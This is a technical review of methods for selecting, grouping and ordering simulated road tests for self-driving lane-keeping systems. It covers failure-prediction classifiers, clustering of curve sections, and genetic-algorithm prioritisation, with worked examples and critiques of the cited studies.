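Güllü and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset has too few roads to train a neural network. That may explain the second and fourth rows but not the third, where the network was trained on all 10,000 roads and was still no more accurate than always answering "pass". Both datasets came from the same generator, with the same driver and settings, but they may come from different versions of the simulator. Birchler and colleagues had to create the smaller dataset because a new version of BeamNG.tech was not compatible with older ones. If the simulator version caused the difference, an update could be enough to make a good predictor useless.

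### The 2025 competition

In a contest at ICST, a software testing conference, Birchler and colleagues tested five tools on other roads, from the 36 collections of SensoDat. For each collection, a tool could prepare with 80% of the roads and their results, then had to select from the remaining 20%, about 181 roads on average. The baseline selected each road with a probability of one half.

The organisers did not report retention, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It is each tool's average number of selected roads multiplied by its average precision, then divided by 70, the approximate number of failures in an average suite.

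| Tool | Share selected | Precision | Simulation time per failure | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 37% | 0.80 | 65 | 78% |
| DRVN Tool | 8% | 0.74 | 73 | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 40% | 0.54 | 116 | 55% |
| CertiFail | 26% | 0.52 | 129 | 35% |
| DETOUR | 38% | 0.47 | 124 | 45% |
| Random | 49% | 0.38 | 156 | 48% |

ITS4SDC had the best precision and the lowest simulation time per failure, 58% below random selection. Most of the saving comes from precision, because a team simulates an average of 1.2 roads to find a failure instead of 2.6. The rest may come from shorter drives, since the simulator stops as soon as the car exceeds the limit. ITS4SDC's precision was also fairly steady, at least 0.69 in all 36 suites.

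The estimated retention of 78% for 37% of the roads is very close to what Güllü and colleagues' data imply. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the roads it learned from, because SensoDat also contains roads from AmbieGen and FreneticV, while the training roads all came from Frenetic. It also makes it more likely that the failure on the 3,559 roads is peculiar to that dataset. However, although the organisers did not give entrants the competition's test suites, the SensoDat results had been public since early 2024, so entrants could have trained on some of the same roads. Nothing in the published descriptions indicates that the ITS4SDC team did.

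The DRVN Tool came close to ITS4SDC in precision, but only by selecting very few roads. DETOUR selected about as many roads as ITS4SDC but did only moderately better than chance. Computing time was not a deciding factor for any of them. Even the slowest, DETOUR, took about a minute to prepare and 16 seconds to select roads, roughly as long as a few simulated drives.

### Adding measurements from the drive

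Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues asked whether driving features improve the prediction. They began with 19 road features and 181 driving features of 6,122 SensoDat roads, which they describe as half passes and half failures. They used instance space analysis to select the features most closely related to the results. This method first discarded every feature whose correlation with the result was weaker than 0.3, which left 16. It then grouped similar features and kept the combination that predicted the results best, which consisted of five road features and five driving features.

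The road features were length, the area enclosed by the curves, and the maximum, minimum and standard deviation of the angles. Three of the driving features described steering. The others were the car's highest altitude, which rises slightly when the car leans in a fast bend, and the variation in its electronic stability control, a system that intervenes when the car starts to skid.

The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the roads and tested them on the rest. Random forests did best overall. The last column below gives the estimated precision if only 5% of roads failed. If r is recall and P is precision on a balanced sample, the share of passing roads wrongly predicted to fail is a = r(1 − P)/P. If a share s of all roads fails, precision is sr / (sr + (1 − s)a).

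| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision if 5% of roads fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving features | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.783 | 0.14 |
| Road features | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.55 |

On a balanced sample, always answering "fail" gives an F1 of 0.667, so even the driving features alone add some information. But the high precision depends on how common failures are. If only 5% of roads failed, about two in three roads selected by their road features would pass, a precision of about 0.35. That estimate would rise to 0.46 if the sample was really a random draw from SensoDat in which 39% of roads fail.

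Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present the combined classifier as a way to predict results without running the simulation. It cannot do this for a road that no model has driven, because the driving features exist only after a drive. In their experiment, these features came from the same drive whose result the classifier had to predict, so a team would already have the result by the time it had the features.

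The combined score, an F1 of 0.936, could be relevant if a team used measurements from the old model's drive to predict how the new model will do on the same road. The study did not test this use, so the score does not show how well it would work. For a new road, the relevant score is 0.889.

### Long straights and sharp bends

The same study reports that BeamNG.AI tends to fail on roads where a long straight leads into a sharp bend. The car accelerates on the straight, enters the bend too fast and needs an abrupt steering correction, which often carries it over the limit. Roads with one bend after another, or with a single continuous curve, caused fewer problems because the car had less opportunity to speed up. The car also failed less often on roads with more left turns (the correlation between the number of left turns and failure was −0.59).

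This agrees with what Güllü and colleagues saw in their drives and explains why the number of bends in a road is a poor guide to its difficulty. The finding also depends on how BeamNG.AI chooses its speed. A neural network that drives slowly everywhere would have less trouble with long straights and might fail for other reasons.

The study's correlation between road length and failure is harder to reconcile with other work. It was by far the strongest correlation, at −0.71, which means that shorter roads failed much more often. Yet Güllü and colleagues found no clear differences in whole-road features between passing and failing roads with the same driver, and in the SDC-Scissor experiment, picking the longest roads found more failures than random selection.

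Differences between the datasets might explain this, or the calculation may have used the path the car drove instead of the planned road. Since a drive ends when the car fails, a failed road would then appear shorter, with fewer turns, and would seem to end at the bend where the car left the lane. The classifier would be predicting failure from features that the failure had changed. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues define the feature as the total distance of the road, which would avoid this problem, but the correlation is large enough that it is worth checking in their published data which path they used. If they used the driven path, the explanation about speed would still be plausible, but the F1 of 0.889 might not be.

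### Typical roads and repeated failures

The main objection to selecting only roads likely to cause failures is that it leaves out ordinary roads. That may be acceptable when searching for weaknesses in a single driving model, but it is a serious problem in regression testing, because a new failure can occur only on a road that the old model passed.

ITS4SDC's results on its 10,000 roads show how large the effect could be. Suppose BeamNG.AI is the old model and a team uses ITS4SDC's predictions to choose roads for its successor. The reduced suite would contain about 3,700 roads, but only about 600 of them could reveal a new failure, because the old model already failed the rest. The old model passed 6,147 of the 10,000 roads. If new failures were spread evenly over those, the reduced suite would contain 10% of them, compared with 37% for a random selection of the same size.

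New failures are probably not spread evenly. The roads that ITS4SDC wrongly expected to fail may well be ones that the old model only just managed, where a small loss of skill would show first. The true figure could therefore be much higher than 10%, but none of these experiments measured it. A better classifier would make the problem worse, since a perfect one would select only roads that the old model had failed. If the old model has already driven the whole suite, a team doesn't need a classifier to find those roads. Prediction is more useful for newly generated roads that have no results yet, as in SDC-Scissor's six-hour experiment. Even then, a team may have to retrain the classifier after a model change, because SDC-Scissor's predictions transferred poorly between BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI.

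Selecting by predicted failure can also fill the reduced suite with roads that expose the same problem. Closely related roads have nearly identical features, so a classifier scores them similarly and, if it selects one, will probably select them all. SDC-Scissor and ITS4SDC evaluate each road separately, without checking whether a similar one is already in the selection. The two extra features that Birchler and colleagues call "diversity metrics" do not prevent this, because they measure how much a single road curves, not how much it differs from others.

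The competition's diversity score is the average curvature of the selected roads. It averaged 0.036 for ITS4SDC and 0.039 for random selection, and the organisers found no clear difference between any of the tools. This shows that ITS4SDC did not simply choose the roads with the sharpest bends, but not whether the roughly 55 failures it found in each suite came from many different problems or only a few. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, a contest for road generators, evaluated the diversity of the failures themselves, which is closer to what a selection contest would need.

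Similar roads can also make a classifier look better than it is. When researchers divide a dataset at random, closely related roads can end up in both the training and the test data, so the classifier may be tested on variants of roads it has already seen. A stricter test would keep all roads from one run of the generator in the same set. None of the studies describes doing this.

Ordering the whole suite avoids a fixed cut-off, so no road is excluded. Aryan and colleagues made ordering the task of the 2026 contest, and *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) ranks roads by their predicted probability of failure. Ordinary roads therefore come last, and similar failures can still crowd the top of the list. Ali and colleagues group similar roads first, to keep many versions of one bend from using up the time available for other roads.

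## How are similar stretches of road grouped, and which roads stand for each group?

Ali and colleagues group short stretches of road instead of whole roads. Two roads that look quite different can still share the bend that makes the car leave its lane. According to the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, only a short part of a road determines an out-of-bounds failure. The method cuts every road into sections, groups similar sections, and chooses up to three from each group. It then finds roads that contain the chosen sections, and these roads form the reduced suite. Ali's thesis describes the method in more detail than the paper and changes the last step.

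### Cutting roads into sections

Curvature measures how sharply a road bends. It is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend, so a bend with a 50-metre radius has a curvature of 0.02 per metre, and a straight has a curvature of 0. Since a road consists of separate points, Ali and colleagues estimate the curvature at each point from the circle that passes through it and its two neighbours.

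For three consecutive points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), they first calculate

det = (x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁)(x₃ − x₂)

This number is positive if the road turns left, negative if it turns right, and 0 if the points lie on a line. If a, b and c are the distances between the three points, the radius is

radius = a × b × c / (2 × |det|)

The curvature is 1/radius and has the same sign as det. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (19.8, 2) give det = 10 × 2 − 0 × 9.8 = 20. The distances are 10, 10.0 and 19.9 metres, so the radius is 49.8 metres and the curvature is 0.020 per metre to the left.

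The program then labels each point as part of a straight, a left curve or a right curve. The curvature threshold is 0.015 per metre, which corresponds to a radius of 66.67 metres and comes from American guidance on highway design. The program checks the values at the point and the next two points, so that one noisy value doesn't split a straight in two. The point belongs to a straight if all three values are between −0.015 and 0.015, a left curve if all three are above 0.015, and a right curve if all three are below −0.015. Otherwise, it keeps the label of the point before it.

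Suppose a road has curvatures of 0.000, 0.001, 0.002, 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.001, 0.000 and 0.000 at successive points. The first point belongs to a straight. The second and third keep that label because the three values starting at each of them fall on both sides of the threshold. The left curve starts at the fourth point, where that value and the next two all exceed the threshold, and ends after the sixth. A single value of 0.020 in the middle of a straight would not start a new section. A real bend that spans only one or two points doesn't get its own section either, so the result depends on how closely the points are spaced.

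Consecutive points with the same label form a section. The program merges any section shorter than 10 metres into the one before it.

A fixed threshold also does not account for speed, so a curve just under it counts as straight however fast the car is going. On a curve with a 66.67-metre radius, a car's sideways acceleration is about 0.7 m/s² at 25 km/h, which is hardly noticeable, but 5.7 m/s² at 70 km/h, more than half the acceleration of gravity. Ali suggests trying thresholds between 0.010 and 0.025 per metre, and a team with a fast driving model has reason to start at the lower end.

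### Comparing the shapes of two curves

The program compares only curves that turn in the same direction. It compares each pair's lists of curvature values using dynamic time warping, an algorithm that can match sequences of different lengths by pairing one value with several neighbouring values in the other sequence.

For example, one curve might have the values 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and another 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02. Both have a gentle entry, a tight middle and a gentle exit, but the second has a longer entry. Comparing the values position by position would show large differences. Dynamic time warping pairs the first value of the short curve with the first two of the long one, so the remaining values line up and the total difference is 0.

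To find the best pairing of a sequence p with a sequence q, the algorithm fills in a table, in which each entry is the lowest total difference up to that point:

D(i, j) = |pᵢ − qⱼ| + min(D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1))

The last entry is the total for the whole pair. Ali and colleagues use a version scaled from 0 for identical curves to 1 for completely different ones.

A short curve can also match part of a longer one. A car that has driven the long curve has already driven the shape of the short one, so testing the short curve separately may add little. The program therefore has a second way to compare curves of very different lengths. It slides the short curve along the long one, calculates the warping distance at every position, and keeps the lowest. If the short curve has the values 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 and the long one has 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, the short curve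 fits exactly from the second position, so the distance is 0.

The choice between the two comparisons depends on the length ratio, which is the number of points in the shorter curve divided by the number in the longer one. Both the paper and the thesis print this condition the wrong way round. They say that curves with a ratio below 0.8 have similar lengths and can be compared directly, but a ratio below 0.8 means that the lengths differ by more than a fifth. The intended rule must be

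- ratio of 0.8 or more: compare the whole curves directly
- ratio below 0.8: slide the shorter curve along the longer one

As printed, the condition would also send two curves of equal length to the sliding comparison, where the printed formula yields no positions to try. The mistake is therefore probably only in the text, but anyone implementing the method from the text would need to reverse the condition.

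### Adding how the car drove

Two curves with the same shape can be easy and hard for the same driving model, for instance because the car reaches one of them at a higher speed. Ali and colleagues therefore add four driving features for each section, taken from an earlier run of the full suite:

- the standard deviation of the car's speed
- the standard deviation of the steering angle
- the average size of the cross-track error
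- the standard deviation of the yaw rate, which is how fast the car's nose turns left or right

A standard deviation measures how much a value varies. A high one for the steering angle means that the car kept correcting its course.

The features have different units, so the program rescales each one to run from 0, for the section with the lowest value, to 1, for the section with the highest. The driving distance between two sections is the average of the four differences:

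d_drive = (|s₁ − s₁′| + |s₂ − s₂′| + |s₃ − s₃′| + |s₄ − s₄′|) / 4

This kind of rescaling is sensitive to extreme values. If one section has an average cross-track error of 3 metres and all the others have between 0.1 and 0.5 metres, the others are rescaled to values between 0 and 0.14. The feature then hardly distinguishes a good drive from a mediocre one, although it still separates the bad section from the rest.

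The final distance mixes shape and driving:

d = (1 − w) × d_shape + w × d_drive

With the default weight w of 0.5, two curves with a shape distance of 0.1 and a driving distance of 0.7 are 0.4 apart. If w is 0, only shape counts, and the same curves are 0.1 apart. A team needs to set w to 0 when no model has driven the roads yet. Ali and colleagues recommend a low weight after a major change of architecture, because the old model's driving features may no longer apply.

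### Building the groups

The program groups road sections by agglomerative clustering. Each section starts as its own group. The program then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until all remaining groups are too far apart to merge.

When groups contain several sections, "closest" can be defined in more than one way. Ali and colleagues use complete linkage, in which the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a section in one and a section in the other. Using the smallest distance instead can produce long chains. Ten curves, each 0.1 away from the next, could all end up in one group even if the first and last were 0.9 apart. Complete linkage prevents this because no two sections in a group can be further apart than the stopping threshold.

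Ali's thesis gives a formula for setting this threshold automatically. It starts from the coefficient of variation of all the pairwise distances, CV, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Values below 0.1 count as 0.1, and values above 1 count as 1. Then

p = 90 − 30 × (CV − 0.1) / 0.9

and the threshold is the p-th percentile of the distances, the value that p percent of them fall below. The formula gives the 90th percentile when the distances are all similar and the 60th when they vary a lot. The explanation beneath it has this the other way round, with the 60th percentile for similar distances and the 90th for varied ones. Ali's stated aim, to avoid too many small groups when the data vary a lot, fits the explanation better than the formula. The two versions agree at the 75th percentile, when CV is 0.55, and differ most at the extremes.

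The threshold is loose in both versions. Even at the 60th percentile, two curves can share a group while differing more than most pairs of curves in the suite. A group is therefore a broad category, such as gentle left curves that the car drove smoothly, and its members need not be near-duplicates.

The program never has to force a section into a group, so a rare curve stays alone if every possible merger would put it together with something beyond the threshold. Ali contrasts this method, agglomerative clustering, with k-means and DBSCAN. K-means requires the number of groups in advance and assigns every curve to one of them, so an unusual curve would end up in the nearest large group. DBSCAN groups curves in dense regions and can label isolated ones as noise, which would remove the corner cases that a tester wants to keep. Agglomerative clustering also gives the same groups every time for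 the same data, while k-means can give different ones depending on its random starting point.

Because the threshold is loose, only very unusual curves end up in a group of their own. Moderately unusual ones join a larger group, and their roads enter the reduced suite only if the next step selects them. A curve may also be alone for an uninteresting reason, such as a glitch in the recorded drive, and its road still takes a place in the suite.

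The two texts are less clear about straights. Both exclude straights from shape comparison because one straight looks like another, but according to the thesis, the program also clusters them separately. If it does, only the driving features can distinguish them. In the thesis, the reduced suite always includes straights.

### Choosing sections, then roads

In a group of up to three sections, every section is a representative. From larger groups, the program picks three sections, one each with low, medium and high mean curvature. Ali describes three as a compromise, since a single representative would not reflect the variety within a group, while many would defeat the purpose of grouping.

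This gives rare curves far more weight than common ones. A group of 500 similar curves has three representatives, so each curve has a 0.6% chance of being one, while a curve in a group by itself is certain to be included. The failure rate in the reduced suite is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in the full suite.

A car has to drive a whole road to reach a particular curve, so the program needs roads that contain the representatives. In the January 2026 paper, the program adds the road that each representative comes from. In the thesis, it uses a greedy method for the set-cover problem. It repeatedly picks the road that contains the most representatives not yet covered, until all of them are covered.

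Greedy selection does not always find the smallest suite. Suppose there are six representatives, numbered 1 to 6, and road X contains 1 to 4, road Y contains 1, 3 and 5, and road Z contains 2, 4 and 6. The program would pick X first and then need both Y and Z, although Y and Z alone would cover all six. Its suite is usually reasonably close to the smallest, though, and finding the exact minimum can take far too long for large suites.

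The greedy step makes the suite smaller only if the program recognises the same section in several roads. If every section belongs to exactly one road, every road with a representative has to be in the suite, whatever order the program picks them in. Ali assumes that the program finds shared sections, which is plausible because the generators reuse stretches of earlier roads.

The size of a reduced suite gives a minimum for the number of groups, because each selected road supplies at least one representative and no group has more than three. The method selected 206 of 964 roads in one AmbieGen collection, so there were at least 69 groups. It selected 27 of 928 roads in a Frenetic collection, which means at least nine groups. AmbieGen's separate straights and turns probably produce a wider variety of sections than Frenetic's smooth curves.

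### An example with four roads

The example uses four invented roads, A to D, which contain six left curves in total, and leaves out the straights. To keep the arithmetic short, each curve has constant curvature and four equal rescaled driving features, so one driving value can stand for all four. Curves A2 and C1 have the same shape because roads A and C inherited them from the same parent, but the car drove C1 slightly worse.

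| Curve | Road | Curvature per metre | Driving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.020 | 0.0 |
| A2 | A | 0.032 | 0.3 |
| B1 | B | 0.022 | 0.6 |
| C1 | C | 0.032 | 0.4 |
| D1 | D | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| D2 | D | 0.060 | 1.0 |

All six exceed the threshold of 0.015, so they count as left curves. The shape distance between two of them is their difference in curvature divided by 0.040, the largest difference in the example. For A1 and B1, this is 0.002/0.040 = 0.05. Their driving distance is 0.6, so with a weight of 0.5 the mixed distance is (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.325. The same calculation gives the mixed distance for every other pair.

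| | A2 | B1 | C1 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| A2 | | 0.275 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| B1 | | | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.675 |
| C1 | | | | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| D1 | | | | | 0.900 |

The 15 distances have a mean of 0.418 and a standard deviation of 0.281, so the CV is 0.67. The printed formula sets the threshold at the 71st percentile, which is 0.63, while the version in Ali's explanation sets it at the 79th, which is 0.68. Both thresholds produce the same groups here.

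The program first merges A2 with C1, at a distance of 0.050, and then A1 with D1, at 0.100. B1 joins A2 and C1 at 0.275, its distance from the further of the two. The groups {A2, B1, C1} and {A1, D1} then merge at 0.350, the distance between A1 and C1. D2 would join at 1.000, which is over the threshold, so the program stops. This leaves five curves in one group and D2, a hairpin with a radius of about 17 metres, on its own.

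D2 represents itself. A1, D1 and A2 represent the group of five because they have the lowest, middle and highest curvature. C1 is a copy of A2 and ties with it for the highest. Roads A and D contain all four representatives, so they form the reduced suite, and roads B and C are deferred. If the program treated C1 as a separate section and chose it over A2 as the sharpest curve, the suite would also have to include road C.

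The example also shows a weakness, because road B is deferred even though its curve B1 has the second-worst driving value of the six. That value increased B1's distance from A1 and D1, but not enough to separate it from their group, and the program then picked the representatives by curvature alone. With a threshold of 0.25, B1 would have been its own group, and road B would have been in the reduced suite.

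### Deng and colleagues' scenes

An earlier method groups scenes instead of curves. *Scenario-based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents STRaP, a tool for Baidu's Apollo. Apollo is a full driving system with separate modules for tasks such as recognising traffic lights, predicting what other vehicles will do, and planning a path. Its developers can test a new version of a module by replaying recorded sensor data and comparing the module's output with the old version's.

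STRaP turns each moment of a recording into a list of codes for what is present. For example, a red, round, vertically mounted traffic light becomes 22, 34, 39, 41, and four zeros mean there is no traffic light. If a developer has changed only one module, STRaP keeps only the codes relevant to that module's inputs and outputs, plus a few it always keeps, such as those for intersections and stop signs.

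STRaP then smooths out very brief changes in the codes, which are probably detection errors, and cuts the recording into scenes wherever the codes still change. Ten minutes on an empty motorway become one scene. STRaP keeps only the first 45 frames of each scene, about three seconds. It groups scenes only if their codes match exactly, without using a distance measure or threshold, and keeps one scene from each group.

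To rank the remaining scenes, STRaP weights each code by its rarity, dividing the total number of frames by the number that contain the code. In a recording of 1,000 frames, a traffic light visible in 500 has a weight of 2, and a pedestrian visible in 20 has a weight of 50. A scene's score is essentially the sum of the weights of its codes, so scenes with many objects, especially rare ones, come first.

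Deng and colleagues tested STRaP on Apollo 5.0 with recordings from three simulated maps. They put small errors, such as a changed constant or a reversed condition, into nine files for each of four modules, which gave 36 changed versions of Apollo to test on each map. They counted a fault as detected if a module's output changed in more than 10% of the frames, because Apollo's output could vary by up to that much without a change to the code.

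STRaP cut replay time by 34% to 77%, depending on the map and the module. Deng and colleagues report that the shortened recordings still revealed 428 of 433 faults (98.8%), but the rows of their results add up to 438 of 444 (98.6%). All six missed faults involved traffic lights on one map, where the errors were so brief that STRaP had probably discarded the frames that showed them. STRaP's ranking reached an average APFD of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for a random order. Ranking scenes by how often they called the changed function scored only 0.44, which is further evidence that code coverage is a poor guide for such systems.

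These were regression tests with an old version and a changed one, which is rare in this field. But the changes were artificial errors in ordinary C++ code, one file at a time. Deng and colleagues could not alter the neural networks, so the high share of faults found does not show how well the method would work after retraining. The three recordings were also short, about four minutes in total.

STRaP would not transfer directly to lane-keeping. On SensoDat's empty roads, nearly every frame would have the same codes, so STRaP would keep almost nothing. Unlike a road test, replay also can't show a small steering error building up until the car leaves the lane, because the recorded images stay the same whatever the new model does.

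### What "covered" means

In Ali and colleagues' method, a reduced suite covers the full suite if it contains every representative section. The program adds roads until all these sections are included, so coverage is always complete and does not measure quality. Raising the stopping threshold would produce fewer groups and a smaller suite, but coverage would still be complete.

Coverage is also relative to the roads in the full suite. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that SensoDat has no intersections, roundabouts or sharp zigzags because the tool competitions' rules excluded them. Grouping existing sections can't cover conditions that none of the roads contain, or show which conditions are missing.

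A fixed grid can show which kinds of failure are missing from a test suite. The organisers of the 2023 competition described each failure by four features and divided the range of each feature into ten intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. Similar failures fall into the same cell or neighbouring ones, and an empty cell is a combination of features that the roads have not produced. If a team keeps the intervals the same, it can also compare the coverage of different suites, which is harder with clusters because they change whenever the suite does. But the cell boundaries are arbitrary, so two nearly identical curves can fall into different cells, and many cells may describe roads that are impossible to build.

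Researchers also disagree about whether covering many road shapes is enough to cover many kinds of driving. Ali argues that it isn't, because differently shaped roads can require the same driving. Klikovits and colleagues tested this on more than 97,000 roads with recorded drives by two driving agents. They compared 53 ways of measuring how varied a set of roads is, and found that sets with more varied shapes led to more varied driving. The best measure, a feature map, had a correlation of 0.95 with driving variety.

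Both can be right, because Klikovits and colleagues compared whole sets of roads, while Ali's argument is about individual pairs. A varied set can produce varied driving overall and still contain many pairs of roads that the car drives in the same way. The correlation is a good reason for a team without driving data to group roads by shape. It does not show that choosing roads by shape alone will find the failures, because driving can vary without the car failing.

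### What a group can hide

The shape comparison largely ignores how long a bend is. On a curve with a 50-metre radius, a 20-metre section turns the car by 23 degrees and a 60-metre section by 69 degrees. Their curvature values are identical, so the short curve fits inside the long one and the shape distance is 0. Ali notes that testing the long curve covers the short one but not the reverse. The distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which curve covers the other. If both are in the same large group, the program can't use mean curvature to favour the long one, because the two values are equal, and the 23-degree bend could stand for the 69-degree one.

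Grouping single sections also separates a bend from the road before it. A sharp bend after a long straight and the same bend after a slow corner have a shape distance of 0, although the first is far more dangerous for a driver like BeamNG.AI. The driving features can distinguish them only indirectly, because they include how much the speed varied but not how high it was. A car that takes a bend at a steady 60 km/h has the same speed variation as one at a steady 20 km/h. Adding the speed at the start of each section would be a simple improvement.

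S-bends have a similar problem, because the program cuts each one into a left curve and a right curve, which go into different groups. A reduced suite can then contain both halves on separate roads but no S-bend. Ali and colleagues write that their method captures such combinations through the order of neighbouring sections, but neither the distance formula nor the choice of representatives uses that order. The car still drives each road whole, so the reduced suite will include many combinations anyway, but only by chance.

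If the old model's drive ends when the car leaves the lane, the remaining sections of that road have no driving features. A team then has to group those sections by shape alone or have the old model drive them from a new starting position.

Choosing representatives by curvature matters most for finding new failures. Within a group, a natural place to look for a new failure is the curve that the old model barely managed, but the program is no more likely to pick it than a curve with the same bend that the car drove perfectly. A team could replace the medium-curvature representative with the section that had the largest cross-track error, without adding representatives. In the four-road example, B1 would then replace D1, but the suite would grow from two roads to three because road D is still needed for the hairpin.

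## In what order should the roads be run?

Even in a reduced suite, the order of the roads matters whenever testing might stop early, for example because developers want to start fixing the first failures or because the simulator is available only overnight. Researchers have tried three ways to order the roads. SDC-Prioritizer starts with roads that are varied and quick to simulate. Ali and colleagues start with roads that are complex or that the old driving model had trouble with. The tools in the 2026 competitions use neural networks to rank roads by how likely the system is to fail on them.

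### Varied, cheap roads first

Birchler and colleagues introduced SDC-Prioritizer in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023. It puts roads that differ from each other near the start, so that a team sees many kinds of road early, and favours short drives, so that more roads fit into the available time. It does not predict which roads the lane-keeping system will fail on.

The method describes each road by the same 16 features that SDC-Scissor uses. It rescales them so that lengths in metres don't outweigh numbers of turns. Some of the features overlap, so Birchler and colleagues used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping features into independent ones. They kept the ten new features that together account for 98% of the variation. The distance between two roads is the straight-line distance between their sets of ten values.

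A suite of several thousand roads has too many possible orders to try them all, so SDC-Prioritizer uses a genetic algorithm, as the road generators do. Each member of the population is a complete order of the suite, stored as a list of road numbers. To combine two orders, the program copies the start of one and then adds the missing roads in the sequence they follow in the other, so every road still appears exactly once. For example, cutting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 after the second road and combining it with 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 gives 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. A mutation swaps two roads, reverses part of the list, or moves one road to another position. The program keeps 100 orders at a time and runs for 4,000 generations.

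SDC-Prioritizer has two versions. One gives each order a single score, which should be as high as possible:

score = sum over positions i = 2 to n of distance(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) / (cost(tᵢ) × i)

Here tᵢ is the road in position i and cost(tᵢ) is its simulation time. A road adds a lot to the score if it is very different from the road before it, takes little time and comes early.

The other version keeps variety and cost apart:

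variety = sum over i = 2 to n of distance(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) / i

cost = sum over i = 1 to n of cost(tᵢ) / i

Variety should be high and cost low. The division by i gives early positions more weight in both sums.

Suppose a suite has three roads, U, V and W. U and V are nearly the same, at a distance of 1 from each other, and each takes 20 seconds to run. W is at a distance of 5 from both and takes 50 seconds. Swapping U and V makes no difference, so there are three orders to compare.

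| Order | Single score | Variety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, V, W | 0.058 | 2.17 | 46.7 |
| U, W, V | 0.133 | 4.17 | 51.7 |
| W, U, V | 0.142 | 2.83 | 66.7 |

The single score favours W, U, V, although U, W, V scores better on both variety and time, because the sum starts at the second road and so leaves out the first road's time. One road hardly matters in a suite of thousands, but the example shows that a single score can rank a poor compromise first. The two-objective version would discard W, U, V and keep the other two orders, since neither beats the other on both variety and time. It uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives, and then picks the order closest to an ideal point, which combines the best variety score and the best time score among the remaining orders.

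Both versions compare each road only with the one just before it. An order that alternates between two kinds of road, such as hairpins and long straights, can therefore get a high variety score even if the roads of each kind are nearly identical.

### SDC-Prioritizer's results

Birchler and colleagues tested the method on roads from a generator called AsFault. BeamNG.AI drove 1,178 roads at a risk factor of 1 and 5,638 at a risk factor of 1.5, and Driver.AI drove 5,630. A drive failed if the car strayed more than two metres from the lane centre. They repeated each genetic search 30 times.

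The two baselines were a random order and a greedy method. At each step, the greedy method divides each remaining road's average distance from the roads already chosen by that road's simulation time, then adds the road with the highest result. The table gives the average cost-aware score (APFDc) over the three suites and, for two of them, the number of failures found in the first 20% of the simulation time. The failure counts for the random order come from its best run.

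| Method | Average APFDc | BeamNG.AI at 1, of 312 failures | Driver.AI, of 1,045 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives | about 0.825 | 234 | 845 |
| Greedy | 0.795 | 203 | 760 |
| One objective | 0.765 | 176 | 719 |
| Random | 0.499 | 87 | 225 |

The two-objective version beat every other method in every run, though its lead over the much simpler greedy method was small. Birchler and colleagues give its average gain over random order as 25.5%, but the averages they report for the two differ by about 33 percentage points. For BeamNG.AI at 1.5, they also report that the best random order found 154 failures in the first fifth of the time, but 2,543 of those roads fail, so a random order should find about 500. The failure counts may come from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

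The results for the other two suites look too good for a method that uses no information about failures. On Driver.AI, the two-objective version found 81% of the failures in the first 20% of the time. If all drives took equally long, that would be about 1,126 roads, and three quarters of them would have failed. Yet SDC-Scissor's classifier, which used the same 16 features and was trained on known results, reached a precision of only 23% for Driver.AI.

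The difference probably comes from the simulation times, which Birchler and colleagues took from earlier runs. If a drive ended when the car left its lane, failing roads would have short recorded times, so running the quickest roads first would mean running failing roads first. This is uncertain because AsFault can record several out-of-bounds episodes in one drive, which suggests that the car sometimes kept driving after leaving its lane. The failing roads may also have had short times because the roads themselves were shorter.

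Running the quickest roads first also raises APFDc when failures are unrelated to running time. Suppose five roads take 10 seconds each, five take 50, and all are equally likely to fail. Running the 10-second roads first gives an average APFDc of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a random order. The team finds more failures per hour, but this gain does not come from variety. Among the orders Birchler and colleagues examined, the lowest scores went to those that had the most variety and ran the slowest roads first. Adding a baseline that sorts roads by time alone would show how much variety contributes.

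The single-objective search took about 12.5 minutes on average and the two-objective search 11.5, less than half a percent of the time needed to run the suites. The greedy method was about five times as fast. If a new suite has no recorded run times for its tests, a team would have to estimate them, for instance from the length of each road.

*Search-Based Selection and Prioritization of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses multi-objective search, but for complete driving scenarios instead of empty roads. The method uses results from earlier versions of a driving system to select and order scenarios for a newer one.

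### Roads that were hard for the old model

Ali and colleagues give each road a score that increases with its complexity and with the trouble it caused in earlier drives:

P = αG + βD + H

G measures how complex the road's shape is, D measures how difficult the drive was, and H is a bonus of 0.25 for roads that have failed before and 0 for all others. By default, α and β are both 0.5, so P can range from 0 to 1.25.

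G is the average of three measurements:

- the standard deviation of the road's curvature
- the number of sections with a curvature above 0.015 per metre
- the number of section types on the road, out of straight, left curve and right curve

D is the average of the same four driving features that the method uses to group road sections, measured here over the whole drive.

Ali and colleagues rescale all scores to between 0 and 1 before weighting them. A program should do this for each measurement separately. Curvature may vary by only a few hundredths, while a road can easily have eight curves, so adding the raw values would make G little more than a count of curves. Even after rescaling, a gentle bend adds as much to the count as a hairpin, because the count's limit of 0.015 is the same one that separates curves from straights.

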